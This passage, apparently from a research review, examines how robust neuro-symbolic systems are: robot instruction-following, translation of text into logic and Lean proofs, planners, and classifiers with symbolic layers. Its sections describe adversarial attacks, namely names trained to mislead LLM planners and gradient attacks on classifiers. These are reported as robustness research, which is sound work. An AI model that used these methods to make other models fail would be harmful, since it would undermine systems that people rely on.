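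*NS-VLA* tested eleven end-to-end models on standard and altered tasks after training each on only five demonstrations per task. The strongest, VLA-Adapter, completed 71.2% of the standard tasks and 45.4% of a sample of 1,200 altered ones, so it kept 64% of its standard success rate. ACT fell from 60.0% to 13.1%, and SmolVLA fell from 49.1% to 2.1%, keeping only 4%. Five demonstrations contain little variety, so the drops might be smaller with more demonstrations. Because the drops varied so much between models, a symbolic system could also look robust simply because it was compared with SmolVLA.

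Some robots succeed on the standard tasks while hardly using the instruction. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, trace this to training scenes that allow only one task. If a bowl and an open drawer always appear with the same task, the picture alone reveals what to do. They measure the problem with scene entropy, the average uncertainty about the task that remains for someone who knows the starting scene. When every task has the same number of demonstrations, the formula is

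scene entropy = total of (share of all tasks that start in a scene) × log₂(number of tasks that start in it), over all scenes

A scene with one task has an entropy of 0 bits, and a scene with 16 tasks has an entropy of 4 bits. LIBERO averages 0.88 bits, while RoboFollow averages 3.78 bits because its 75 training tasks share six starting scenes.

Guo and colleagues tested nine end-to-end models, and π0.5 did best. The table shows its average results across the benchmark's four groups of tasks. The intention score counts attempts that target the right object, place or action, even if the robot then fails to complete the task.

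| Change from training | Tasks completed | Intention score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 92.1% |
| Same instruction, objects in swapped positions | 49.6% | 56.0% |
| Same layout, familiar words in new combinations | 27.2% | 38.5% |
| Both changes | 22.5% | 36.1% |

Clumsy movement can't explain most of the fall, since the intention score drops by 56 points. After two objects are swapped, the symbolic command Pick(red block) is still correct, although the arm has to move somewhere else. A new combination of words requires a different action, so failing there is more like ignoring "red" in a request for the red tomato.

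Guo and colleagues conclude that the models treat a sentence as a label for a memorised task. Across all four levels, π0.5 completed 47.3% of tasks with instructions and 5.2% when the instruction was left empty. It therefore depended on the words, but it couldn't reliably recombine them.

Neither a newer vision-language model nor more varied training instructions made robots reliable when scenes or wording changed. Qwen3-VL, the newer model, correctly answered 19 of 20 questions about one group of scenes, while the vision-language part of π0.5 correctly answered 3 after training on robot data. But a robot built on Qwen3-VL completed 65.6% of the unchanged tasks in that group and none after objects swapped places. Training π0.5 with five wordings of each instruction instead of one raised its intention score from 72.8% to 79.0% after a swap, and from 41.5% to 53.0% when both layout and words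 changed. The extra wordings had no consistent effect when the only change was a new combination of words.

In a small trial with a real robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with instructions from its training and 6 of 40 with new ones. The new instructions also involved a different mix of picking and stacking, so the wording may not account for the whole difference.

RoboFollow does not show whether symbols would help, because none of the nine models had an explicit symbolic stage. A rule-based parser should cope with new combinations of familiar words, since it processes each word separately, but a network would still have to find the object that the words refer to.

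### From instruction to steps in NS-VLA

NS-VLA adds symbols to VLA-Adapter, its backbone, which makes it possible to compare a robot with and without them. One of its tasks is to put a black bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet and then close the drawer. Before the robot moves, a fixed grammar with no learned parts turns the instruction into three steps:

1. Pick(black bowl)
2. Place(black bowl, in the bottom drawer of the cabinet)
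3. Close(bottom drawer of the cabinet)

The grammar splits the sentence at "and", works out what "it" refers to, and replaces "put" with "pick" and "place". It has only seven operations: pick, place, open, close, turn on, turn off and push. The objects remain ordinary text, so they keep the modifiers "black" and "bottom".

A pointer marks the current step. The robot acts in bursts of eight small movements, and after each burst the pointer either stays or moves forward by one step. It moves only if at least two bursts have passed, a small neural classifier gives a probability above 50% that the step is complete, and a check on the gripper gives the same result.

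For picking, the gripper check requires that the gripper has been commanded to close and that something is holding its fingers apart. If the fingers close on air, they meet and the check fails. For placing, the robot must have held something and then opened the gripper. Opening, closing and pushing have no gripper check, so for these actions the pointer relies on the classifier and the waiting time.

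The gripper check uses no camera image, so fog or dim light cannot directly change its result. But the check doesn't identify which object the robot is holding, so a robot that picks up a white bowl instead of the black one still passes.

VLA-Adapter, the neural policy, still chooses every movement. It receives the camera images, the robot's state and the full original instruction, with the current step added at the end. Half of its training examples included this step. The policy then attempted each task in simulation eight times in each of eight rounds, and was trained on its successful attempts together with the original demonstrations.

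NS-VLA uses its grammar on only one of LIBERO's four task groups, Long, in which each instruction chains several actions. On the other three, its policy receives the plain instruction, just as VLA-Adapter would. Any difference between the two systems there must come from training, such as the extra practice, not from symbols.

### How much of NS-VLA's lead is robustness?

The main comparison in *NS-VLA* gives these success rates:

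| Test | VLA-Adapter | NS-VLA | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 71.2% | 76.5% | 5.3 |
| All altered tasks | 45.4% | 51.8% | 6.4 |
| Lighting | 58.8% | 71.3% | 12.5 |
| Sensor noise | 42.9% | 55.0% | 12.1 |
| Wording | 48.6% | 56.2% | 7.6 |
| Background | 55.8% | 59.7% | 3.9 |
| Robot's starting position | 19.4% | 23.1% | 3.7 |
| Object layout | 48.4% | 51.6% | 3.2 |
| Camera | 50.8% | 53.4% | 2.6 |

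NS-VLA was already better on the standard tasks, so its lead on the altered ones is partly a better starting point. Dividing each altered score by the standard score gives the share of success that each system kept:

NS-VLA: 51.8 ÷ 76.5 = 68%

VLA-Adapter: 45.4 ÷ 71.2 = 64%

If NS-VLA had kept only 64% of its score on the original tasks, it would have scored about 48.8% on the altered ones. By this calculation, 3.4 points of its 6.4-point lead come from its higher original score and 3.0 from robustness.

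But the two VLA-Adapter scores don't come from the same set of trained networks. Training involves random choices, which are set by a number called a seed. With seed 7, VLA-Adapter failed to learn the Long tasks and scored 0% on them. This failure affects the standard score of 71.2% less, because that score averages the Long results of three seeds. The altered score of 45.4% uses only the seed-7 networks, including the failed one, which solved none of the 300 altered Long tasks.

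Using seed 7 for both scores reverses the result. VLA-Adapter's standard score becomes 63.9%, the average of 90.0%, 87.0%, 78.5% and 0%, so it kept 71% of its success (45.4 ÷ 63.9), slightly more than NS-VLA. On the 900 altered tasks outside Long, VLA-Adapter solved 545 and NS-VLA solved 542. NS-VLA's whole lead, including its large leads for lighting and noise, therefore comes from the Long tasks, on which VLA-Adapter's training had failed.

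A second comparison, on all 2,519 altered Long tasks, is more informative. VLA-Adapter with seed 17, which had trained properly, solved 31.2% of them, and NS-VLA solved 47.1%. On standard Long tasks, this VLA-Adapter had scored 42.5%, slightly below NS-VLA's average of 45.3% over three seeds. NS-VLA's higher standard score probably doesn't explain all of the 16-point gap, so this is the paper's best evidence that training and acting in symbolic steps adds robustness. The evidence is still thin because the choice of seed can matter as much as the choice of system. The NS-VLA network in the main comparison solved only 80 of its 300 altered Long tasks, or 27%.

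The researchers also tested both systems on a real robot arm, where NS-VLA succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts and VLA-Adapter in 40. They varied the objects' positions but did not deliberately disturb the images or reword the instructions.

### What did the symbolic plan add?

The full NS-VLA system succeeded on 40.6% of 500 standard Long episodes. Removing the plan and pointer at test time, with the same trained policy, lowered this to 38.0%. The 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 8.0 points to a gain of 1.2, so the plan may have added nothing at test time. Leaving out the practice stage lowered success much more, by 12.4 points to 28.2%.

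The gripper check made the symbols far more accurate. With it, 68.2% of the pointer's moves matched real progress within three bursts, compared with 23.2% without it. Yet the success rate rose by only 1.6 points. The policy apparently relies mostly on the images and the full instruction, so a misplaced pointer has only a limited effect.

Symbols may have helped more during training. Without the practice stage, NS-VLA averaged 41.2% over three seeds, and VLA-Adapter averaged 29.5%. But VLA-Adapter's average includes the failed network, and its other two networks averaged about 44%. Training with separate steps may therefore protect against failed runs without improving successful ones. All of these tests used unaltered tasks, so they show what the parts contribute to success in general, not to robustness.

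One reworded instruction illustrates how little the policy depends on the plan. The instruction ended with "make sure its closed" instead of a plain request to close the drawer, and the grammar produced only two steps, Pick and Place, with no step for closing it. The robot still closed the drawer and completed the task, though it needed 347 movements, compared with 211 for the original wording. *NS-VLA* presents this as evidence that the plan handled the rewording, but a planner working from those two symbols alone would have left the drawer open. More likely, the policy, which also received the reworded sentence, had learned from it or from the scene to close the drawer.

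Across all 1,537 reworded tasks in LIBERO-Plus, NS-VLA's success rate stayed between 66% and 69% for the first four levels of rewording and fell to 32.2% at the fifth and hardest. VLA-Adapter's fell from 64.3% at the first level to 46.0% at the fourth and 30.1% at the fifth. The VLA-Adapter figures again include the failed network, which doesn't affect NS-VLA's consistency across the first four levels. But NS-VLA had no symbolic plan for three of the four groups of tasks, so its neural policy accounts for much of that consistency.

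### What does a wrong symbol do to a plan?

A planner that receives only symbols can't use the full instruction to correct a wrong one. The symbols were often wrong in DANLI, a 2022 system by Zhang and colleagues that follows written dialogue in simulated kitchens. For each subgoal, such as a clean mug, a language model predicts the object and the predicate, and a destination if the robot must put the object somewhere. In rooms outside the training data, it predicted the object correctly 81.1% of the time, the predicate 65.6% and the destination 76.4%. If the errors were independent, the object and predicate would both be right 53% of the time, and most tasks need several subgoals.

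DANLI nevertheless completed 17.3% of the tasks in new rooms, about twice the 8.4% of an end-to-end model. In familiar rooms, DANLI completed 16.9% and the end-to-end model 8.3%, so neither did worse in new rooms. DANLI was more capable in both settings, but these results show no sign that it was more robust to new rooms.

DANLI records a likely cause whenever it fails. Wrong subgoals accounted for 23.3% of the failures, and searches that never found the required object for 17.6%. In 13.5%, the planner found no plan. Failed interactions with an object made up 13.6%, and failures to match the planned object to the camera view 13.5%. Most of the rest came from errors in the robot's record of the room. DANLI may record the wrong cause when it fails to detect an error.

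Merler and colleagues describe what happens when a vision-language model misjudges a precondition, a fact that must hold before an action is possible. The model can accept a precondition that is false or reject one that is true.

In one block-stacking task, the plan required moving an orange block. The model wrongly classified the block as not being on top of its column, so the planner ruled out the move, found no other way to reach the goal and stopped. In a household task, the goal was to have two windows open. The model wrongly classified an open window as closed, so the planner instructed the robot to open it. The simulator rejected the action, but the planner could keep repeating it for as long as the error persisted.

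In both cases the planner reasoned correctly from a false premise. After one failed attempt to open the window, a person would probably notice that it was already open.

These errors help explain why supplying symbols to a planner worked better than direct planning in the block world (46% against 9%) but worse in the household (5% against 34%). Blocks are easy to tell apart, and the strongest models judged relations such as "left of" almost perfectly. In the household, the symbolic method reached only 11% on the simplest tasks.

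The direct method's lead in the household doesn't mean that it interpreted the images better. When Merler and colleagues gave one model blank images, its success at direct planning fell from 16% to 4% with blocks but stayed at 24% in the household. In the household, the model evidently relied on the written goal, the text about objects out of view and general knowledge of homes. A planner that ignores the picture can't be misled by fog or noise, but it also can't respond to important changes shown in the picture.

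### Can replanning repair the damage?

DANLI has several ways to recover. If a task needs a mug and the robot has not seen one, the planner assumes that a mug exists somewhere and returns the plan Search(Mug), GoTo(Mug), PickUp(Mug). If the robot can't put something into a container because it is full, it follows a hand-written rule and clears the container first. DANLI also updates some symbols from the robot's own actions. After the robot switches on a lamp, for example, DANLI treats the lamp as on, whatever the image classifier outputs.

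In 1,078 sessions in new rooms, Zhang and colleagues counted 2,708 moments when the plan stopped working. Most arose because the robot's record of the room no longer matched the room, and replanning fixed about half of these. Removing replanning lowered task success only from 17.3% to 14.9%. When an action had no effect and replanning didn't help, the other rules fixed only about 12% of cases. Sessions that required a search succeeded only 3.7% of the time.

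Replanning can't help if the new plan starts from the same false fact. Merler and colleagues used a vision-language model to check each action's preconditions before the move and its effects afterwards. If an answer did not match the expected value, the model judged the state again and the planner made a new plan. But the models ran at a setting that removes randomness, so the same question about the same picture should produce the same answer, even if it is wrong.

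Telling the model about its earlier failure made little difference. When Merler and colleagues added the failed action and the earlier answers to the prompt, success stayed at 47% with blocks and rose from 4% to 5% in the household.

### Could the robot keep its uncertainty?

Another way out of the loop is to keep a probability for each fact and change it when an action fails. Suppose that the system gives a probability of 0.9 that a window is closed. Opening a closed window fails one time in ten, and opening an open window always fails. After one failure, the probability that the window was closed is

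(0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.47

After a second failure, the probability that the window is closed falls to 0.08, and the planner can treat the window as open. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. If the window were jammed shut, every attempt to open it would fail, and the system would wrongly conclude that it was open. A planner with hard symbols has no probability to adjust, and it starts again from "closed" unless something overrules the vision-language model. The stacking robot that Wu and Yu tested used its uncertainty before acting, by taking a closer look.

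### Gathering symbols by exploring

A robot can get information from a new viewpoint that it can't get by querying a model again about the same image. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a household agent that explores before it plans. A vision-language model chooses where to look, such as inside the fridge, and proposes facts about what it sees. A separate program accepts a relation such as Inside(apple, fridge) only if several viewpoints support it or the robot confirms it by interacting with the object, such as by briefly picking it up. The agent collects only the facts that the goal requires.

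Checking a relation from several views helps more when the errors in those views are more independent. If the robot wrongly detects a relation in 10% of views, it will make that mistake in both of two independent views only 1% of the time. If it also misses a true relation in 10% of views, it will detect that relation in both views only 81% of the time, so it must sometimes look again. More views don't correct an error that occurs from every angle, so the robot will still accept a false relation or reject a true one.

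A language model then proposes a plan from the accepted facts. PDDL rules restrict the model to actions possible in the current symbolic state, and a search program compares many action sequences. The table shows the success rates on two sets of simulated household tasks. The direct models chose one action at a time from the current image.

| System | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring agent, small model (4 billion parameters) | 94.5% | 90.3% |
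| Exploring agent, large model (27 billion) | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| Same large model, acting directly | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, acting directly | 91.0% | 50.8% |

Albinhassan and colleagues also gave the large model the same collected facts but let it write a plan without the PDDL rules or the search. It succeeded in 61.0% of VirtualHome tasks, slightly below the direct model, and 15.4% of ALFWorld tasks, well below it. So good symbols alone did not help. In ALFWorld, success rose to 32.3% with only the rules added, 29.2% with only the search, and 95.5% with both.

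Few failures remained, and most came from the exploration stage. Across the three model sizes tested, the agent failed to collect the right facts in 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks. A typical cause was a small, low-contrast object, such as a fork on a tabletop, which the model recognised only from close up.

This result contrasts sharply with the 5% household score in ViPlan, but the two studies used different simulators, tasks and models. Collecting fewer facts and testing them more carefully may explain the difference, though neither study isolated that effect. Albinhassan and colleagues also did not add noise, change the lighting or reword anything. A rule-based program read each goal from the benchmark's own symbolic notes, so the agent never had to interpret a person's instruction.

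Once exploration ends, the agent also discards its remaining uncertainty by settling on one description of the room, and it carries out the whole plan without checking that description again. If someone moved the apple out of the fridge after the agent had seen it there, the agent would still go to the fridge.

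## Do programs that translate language into logic give the same answer when the wording changes?

Some neuro-symbolic pipelines take only sentences as input. A language model translates the sentences into a formal language, a step researchers call autoformalization, and an exact program works on the result.

The exact program may be a solver, which works out whether a conclusion follows from the premises, or a proof checker, which confirms that every step of a written proof obeys the rules. Most of the studies below use the proof checker in Lean 4, a programming language for mathematics. Solvers and proof checkers don't make the slips a language model can make halfway through a long argument. But, like the planners in household robots, they can't correct the symbols they receive. A change in wording can affect the answer only through the translation, so the pipeline's robustness depends on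 the translator.

### How an irrelevant sentence can break a deduction

Take a two-sentence puzzle: "Anyone who leaves late misses the train. James left late." The question is whether James misses the train. A correct translation would be:

```
for all x: LeavesLate(x) → MissesTrain(x)
LeavesLate(James)
Question: MissesTrain(James)
```

The solver puts James in place of x in the first line, combines it with the second, and answers yes.

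Suppose someone adds the sentence "True is not false" at the beginning. An extra premise cannot undo a valid deduction, so the answer should still be yes whether the model translates the sentence correctly or leaves it out. But the model may write `not (True = False)` in a formal language that has no symbols called True and False. The parser then rejects the whole file, so the solver never runs, even though the two lines about James are still correct. A language model that reasons in ordinary sentences can skip the added sentence.

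Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They used 520 yes-or-no questions covering nine rules of inference and added up to four irrelevant sentences before each text. Seven language models answered the questions in two ways. In the informal method, the model answered in ordinary language, either directly or after reasoning step by step. In the formal method, it translated the text into first-order logic, the kind used in the train example, for a theorem prover. If a translation did not parse, the researchers substituted a random answer.

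The two methods did about equally well on the original questions. With irrelevant sentences added, the informal method's average accuracy stayed at 73% to 74%, while the formal method's fell by 4 to 11 points. The kind of sentence mattered a great deal, as the results of the formal method with GPT-4o-mini show:

| Added sentences | Example | Translations that parsed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
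| None | | 98% | 84% |
| Encyclopedic facts | The distance from a town | 96% | 82% |
| Logic-like statements | "All dresses are clothes" | 74% | 73% |
| Tautologies | "True is not false" | 87% | 79% |

Encyclopedic facts lowered accuracy the least, even though they are the hardest of these to write in first-order logic. Hoppe and colleagues suggest that the models left these facts out of the translation but were more likely to translate sentences that resembled the rest of the puzzle. Each additional logic-like sentence lowered accuracy further. One tautology lowered accuracy as much as several did, probably because they all raise the same problem of how to write "true" and "false".

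GPT-4o-mini lost accuracy on questions with logic-like distractors mostly because some of its files did not parse. When the files did parse, its accuracy was 80%, about the same as the 81% it reached by reasoning step by step in ordinary language. Smaller models had more trouble with the format, using the wrong keywords or adding conversational phrases to the file. One model with 9 billion parameters produced a usable file for only 4% of these questions.

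Hoppe and colleagues also inserted a "not" into a premise, so that a text might say that all men are immortal, which flipped the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 12 to 13 points on average with both methods. The translations parsed as often as before, so the formal method's extra errors must have been errors of meaning, such as an omitted or misplaced negation. It is less certain how much of the fall came from handling negation badly, because the correct answer was "no" for 340 of the original 520 questions but for only half of the altered ones. A model that tended to answer "no" would lose accuracy even if it handled negation equally well in both sets.

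The models in this study date from 2024, but newer ones are still sensitive to distractors. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) reports that adding distractors lowered the success rate of every model tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

### One concept, two symbols

Synonyms cause a different failure. Suppose a text contains "Every student in the hall passed" and later "Mia is a pupil in the hall". A translator may write Student in the first formula and Pupil in the second. Both formulas are grammatical, but the solver treats Student and Pupil as unrelated symbols, so it can't conclude that Mia passed.

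This could not happen to the household robot's parser, because it picked each argument from a fixed list of 81. The rounding argument for robustness relies on such a list, since different inputs can map to the same symbol only if that symbol already exists. A language model that translates a puzzle usually makes up symbol names as it goes.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, tested this by rewriting five collections of logic puzzles so that repeated concepts appeared in different words. Human and machine raters gave the rewrites average scores of 4.2 to 4.9 out of 5 for preserving the logic. Across six combinations of puzzles and solvers, GPT-4's average accuracy fell from 88% to 57%, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 86% to 49%. These averages come from the paper's task-by-task results. The overall figures in its text, 51% and 24%,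 are too low to match those results.

In a smaller trial with GPT-4, indirect references such as pronouns lowered accuracy the most, by about 27 points. Synonyms lowered it by about 22 points and changes in sentence structure by about 11. For most tasks, the rewording mainly increased the number of files that ran but gave the wrong answer, with little increase in the number that failed to parse or run.

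Telling the models to use one symbol per concept, with examples, made no significant difference. Results improved when the model had to keep a table as it translated, with one row for each concept and its symbol. Before naming anything new, the model had to look for an existing row with the same meaning. If a new phrase only overlapped with an old one, the model split it into parts, so that PopularShow(x) became Popular(x) and Show(x). With the table, GPT-4's average on the rewritten puzzles rose from 57% to 81%, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 49% to 80%. A small 8-billion-parameter model often failed to follow the table format until the researchers trained it on examples.

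### Rewording a mathematical statement

Translators are also sensitive to wording in mathematics, which looks like an easier case because its vocabulary is more precise and Lean has a large shared library of definitions, called Mathlib. But rewording can also improve the translation.

Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on competition problems in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and on undergraduate theorems in Lean 4. The table shows the share of first attempts that compiled, which means that the software accepted them as valid code:

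| Translator and language | Original wording | GPT paraphrase | Claude paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Isabelle | 12.3% | 20.9% | 13.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Isabelle | 10.7% | 12.7% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Lean 4 | 9.7% | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Lean 4 | 37.5% | 45.3% | 47.2% |

The paraphrases helped in five of the eight comparisons, possibly in part because of how Moore and Shah made them. They had a language model describe the correct formal statement in English instead of rewording the original sentence, so the paraphrase may follow the formal statement's structure more closely than a textbook sentence does. They measured meaning only by how many words and phrases the output shared with a reference translation, which can't distinguish a correct statement from one that is missing a "not".

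Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026) controlled the wording more tightly in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*. They wrote 60 rules that each change one feature of a sentence, for example by replacing "if … then" with "whenever", and leave all formulas alone. They compared a model's Lean output before and after each change. Two of their examples show the two ways a translation can go wrong.

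In the first, the theorem is that a group with 132 elements is not simple. (A group is a set with an operation that follows certain rules, and "simple" is a technical property of some groups.) When the wording changed from "if … then" to "implies", OpenAI's o1 wrote SimpleGroup instead of IsSimpleGroup. Mathlib has no definition called SimpleGroup, so the statement did not compile, and anyone who ran it would notice the error.

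In the second, "Prove that" became "We show that" in front of a theorem stating that the numbers from 0 to n − 1 do not form a group under multiplication, where counting starts again at 0 after n − 1. o3 translated the original wording as a statement that no group structure exists on the set, and the new wording as a statement that some number in the set has no inverse. Feng and colleagues count the second translation as an error because its claim is weaker. The first translation matched the reference answer, but it wrongly rules out every operation on the set, not just multiplication, and these numbers do form a group under addition. Valid Lean code can therefore agree with the reference and still misstate the theorem.

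Failures to compile were far more common than changes of meaning. Only 11% to 24% of the outputs from four general-purpose models compiled, with similar rates before and after rewording. But rewording often changed which theorems compiled. Among pairs in which at least one version compiled, the other version failed in 15% (GPT-5.4 on olympiad problems) to 61% (o4-mini on undergraduate theorems) of cases. Random variation between runs can't explain this, because the models returned identical outputs when Feng and colleagues repeated identical requests. When both versions compiled, they were usually almost the same.

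Feng and colleagues also report that 19% to 56% of all pairs were equivalent. That doesn't fit their other results, because by their definition both versions of an equivalent pair must compile, and both compiled in only 7% to 21% of pairs.

### Rewording a whole proof

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, had seven models translate complete proofs as well as the theorems. Each theorem-proof pair came in its original wording and four paraphrases. An output counted as correct only if Lean accepted it and a language model judged both the theorem and the proof faithful to the text.

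On competition problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score rose from 1.2% with the original wording to 12.7% with one of the paraphrases. The score of ProofBridge, a model built for this task, fell from 21.3% to 17.6% with two of them. ProofBridge beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 4.1 points on the original texts, but Gemini was ahead on all four paraphrases. A comparison that uses only one wording per problem can therefore rank models incorrectly.

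The researchers then changed a single number or symbol in the proof, which often made the proof wrong. For example, a proof might go from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 16 instead of 2x = 14. A faithful translation would keep the 16, so that Lean could expose the mistake. Five of the seven models almost always restored the original. Among outputs where the judge could tell which version the model had used, these five kept the altered number or symbol 6.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for ProofBridge and 26.1% for ProofFlow, the two models built for the task.

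This is the same excessive invariance as in a parser that drops "red" from an instruction. It does no harm if the user only wants some valid proof of the theorem. But if the user wants to check their own proof, a translator that silently corrects its mistakes will make a wrong proof look right.

### Renaming the symbols of a planning problem

Another kind of rewording changes only the names in a problem, which can make it look absurd but leaves its logic the same. For example, a set of instructions for stacking blocks might use "melt" for the action "pick-up" and "yellow" for the fact "holding". The rule "after pick-up(A), holding(A) is true" then becomes "after melt(A), yellow(A) is true".

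Renaming does not affect a classical planner, because the planner only checks whether two names are identical. If the goal is yellow(A), it looks for an action whose effect is yellow and finds melt, just as it would have found pick-up for holding. Replacing the names turns every plan for the original problem into a plan for the new one, and vice versa. A language model, however, has learned from ordinary text that people who pick something up are then holding it. That knowledge no longer helps when the names change, and it hurts performance when the new names are misleading.

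Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to find the most harmful names by rewarding it whenever another model's plan failed. A symbolic solver first confirmed that every renamed problem still had a solution. They tried several planning methods, including LLMFP, in which a language model turns the written problem into an optimization problem and code for a solver. The table gives success rates for DeepSeek-R1 on two tasks, one of which is to fetch a key and unlock a door:

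| Task and method | Original names | Random words | Names chosen to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door, model plans alone | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlock a door, LLMFP | 98% | 93% | 3% |
| Stack blocks, model plans alone | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Stack blocks, LLMFP | 72% | 36% | 30% |

On the door task, the method with a solver had the higher success rate of these two with the original names and the lower one with the misleading names. The names did not affect the solver, but the language model had to interpret them to write the solver's input. The problems were in ordinary language. If they had been in PDDL, a planner could have read them directly, with no translation step to attack.

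The misleading names also worked against models that had not been used to train the attack. OpenAI's o4-mini, planning alone, fell from 93% to 16% on the door task. But DeepSeek-R1 could still understand the problems. When Obadinma and Zhu asked it only to guess the ordinary meaning of each name, it recovered most of them, and it planned well once they put its guesses into the problem. Translating the names before planning could therefore be a useful defence, at least where the rest of the description gives enough clues.

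### Errors that a syntax check cannot find

A parser or compiler finds misspelt names, missing brackets and undefined symbols. It accepts any grammatical statement, including those with the following errors:

- **A reversed comparison.** *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example in which > becomes <. The result is valid code, and the solver even returns the same verdict for both versions, namely that a solution exists.
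- **A missing part.** *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that some models simply forget to translate part of a sentence. Models that write PDDL often do this with goals.
- **An invented assumption.** *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that translations of legal texts contained assumptions with no basis in the text, and that translation was the main weak point of systems that combine a language model with a solver.
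- **Two symbols for one concept**, such as Student and Pupil.

Sending error messages back to the model is the most common remedy, and it works on the errors that a parser can find. In Hoppe and colleagues' test with encyclopedic distractors, detailed messages raised the share of Llama 3.1 70B's translations that parsed from 78% to 97%, but accuracy went from 72% to 70%. Before the repair, the system answered at random when a translation didn't parse, so the repaired translations were apparently no more reliable than random guesses. The messages turned errors that a parser could detect into errors that it couldn't, which is arguably worse, since a system can refuse to answer when a translation doesn't parse.

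### Comparing several translations

Translating the same sentence several times may reveal errors of meaning. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system in which a model translates each requirement repeatedly and a solver tests whether the translations are logically equivalent. If their meanings keep differing, the requirement probably has more than one reading. The solver then produces a case in which the readings differ, and the system uses that case to clarify the wording. Agreement between translations is weaker evidence, because a model may make the same mistake every time.

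No translator can resolve every ambiguity. A text may define a number as "the least n for which this equation has no solution", which makes sense only if such an n exists. To translate the phrase faithfully, the model would first have to find out whether one exists, which may be an unsolved or even undecidable problem. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) uses a case like this to argue that a faithful translator must sometimes decline to translate.

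Testing for logical equivalence also wrongly accepts theorems that differ in meaning. Two statements are equivalent if each follows from the other, and any statement that can be proved follows from anything. "2 + 2 = 4" and "there are infinitely many primes" are therefore equivalent, though neither is a translation of the other. The stronger the prover, the more such pairs pass. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, found that under two of four prompts, a language model proved both directions for about two in five pairs that differed in meaning. Their alternative accepts two statements only if a chain of permitted steps, such as logical rearrangement, turns one into the other. The problem is smaller for traffic rules and robot instructions because they are not theorems. When two rules differ in meaning, a solver can usually find a situation that satisfies one and violates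 the other.

### Translating back into language

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a way to check a translation without a reference answer. A model translates a rule into logic, translates the logic back into English, and then translates that English into logic with no memory of the earlier steps. A solver compares the two logical versions. If they differ, a language model looks for the first step that went wrong, and the system redoes that step and those after it, up to three times.

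The study covered 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law. With Claude Opus 4.6, the two versions agreed for 45% of the traffic rules before repairs and 85% after. With GPT-5.2, agreement rose from 61% to 83%, and to 91% when Claude located the errors. Rules with exceptions, nested conditions or thresholds that depend on another quantity were among the hardest to repair.

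Agreement does not guarantee accuracy. As a separate check, Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model to compare each original rule with its English reconstruction. The model classified the two as unrelated or contradictory for about 16% of the rules that had passed, and for about twice that share of the rules that had failed. Passing is therefore some evidence of accuracy, although the small model also makes mistakes on legal text.

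The method can't detect an omission that remains after the logic is translated back into a sentence and then into logic again. If "slice the red tomato" becomes Slice(Tomato), the model will translate that back as "slice the tomato", and the second translation into logic will again be Slice(Tomato). The two logical versions match even though both omit "red". Finding the omission requires comparing the logic with the original sentence, which again depends on a language model or a person.

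## Are classifiers with a symbolic reasoning layer harder to fool than plain networks?

Richards and colleagues found that adding a symbolic reasoning layer made classifiers harder to attack on arithmetic with handwritten digits, but easier to attack on leaves, spoken words and line tracing. It did not help on photographs. They compared two versions of each classifier, both built on the same kind of neural network. The plain version had learned reasoning layers, while the hybrid used a Scallop program for the reasoning.

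### The tasks and the results

The comparison covered five kinds of task:

- **Digits.** The model receives two, three or five images of handwritten digits and has to add them up, or count how many are 3s or 4s. The symbols are the digits.
- **Photographs.** The symbols are 11 concepts, such as "has wheels" and "is mammal". The program looks up which of the ten CIFAR-10 classes has that combination.
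- **Leaves.** The symbols are the leaf's shape, edge and texture, and the program looks up which of 11 classes they belong to.
- **Speech.** Each recording contains one of 13 short words, such as "seven" or "yes". The symbols are up to six speech sounds.
- **Path tracing.** The model has to decide whether a line in a small picture connects two dots. The symbols are 1,024 possible dots, one per pixel, and 1,984 possible links between neighbouring pixels.

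The attacker used projected gradient descent with full access to the model, including the program. The attack budget differed between tasks, so the rows below can't be compared. Attack success rate here means the share of clean accuracy that the attack removed. The ranges cover hybrids that keep different numbers of symbol combinations.

| Task | Budget | Clean accuracy, plain | Clean accuracy, hybrid | Attack success, plain | Attack success, hybrid |
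|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count 3s and 4s, five digits | 0.03 | 97.5% | 98.1–98.5% | 31.4% | 7.1–9.0% |
| Add three digits | 0.03 | 97.5% | 97.8% | 18.1% | 6.6–6.7% |
| Add five digits | 0.03 | 28.3% | 96.3–96.8% | 99.1% | 10.4–11.3% |
| Photographs | 0.03 | 77.2% | 70.8–71.5% | 97.2% | 94.3–97.3% |
| Leaves | 0.007 | 86.3% | 80.9–85.0% | 60.0% | 67.9–78.6% |
| Speech | 0.001 | 86.2% | 84.8–87.7% | 66.4% | 81.0–86.9% |
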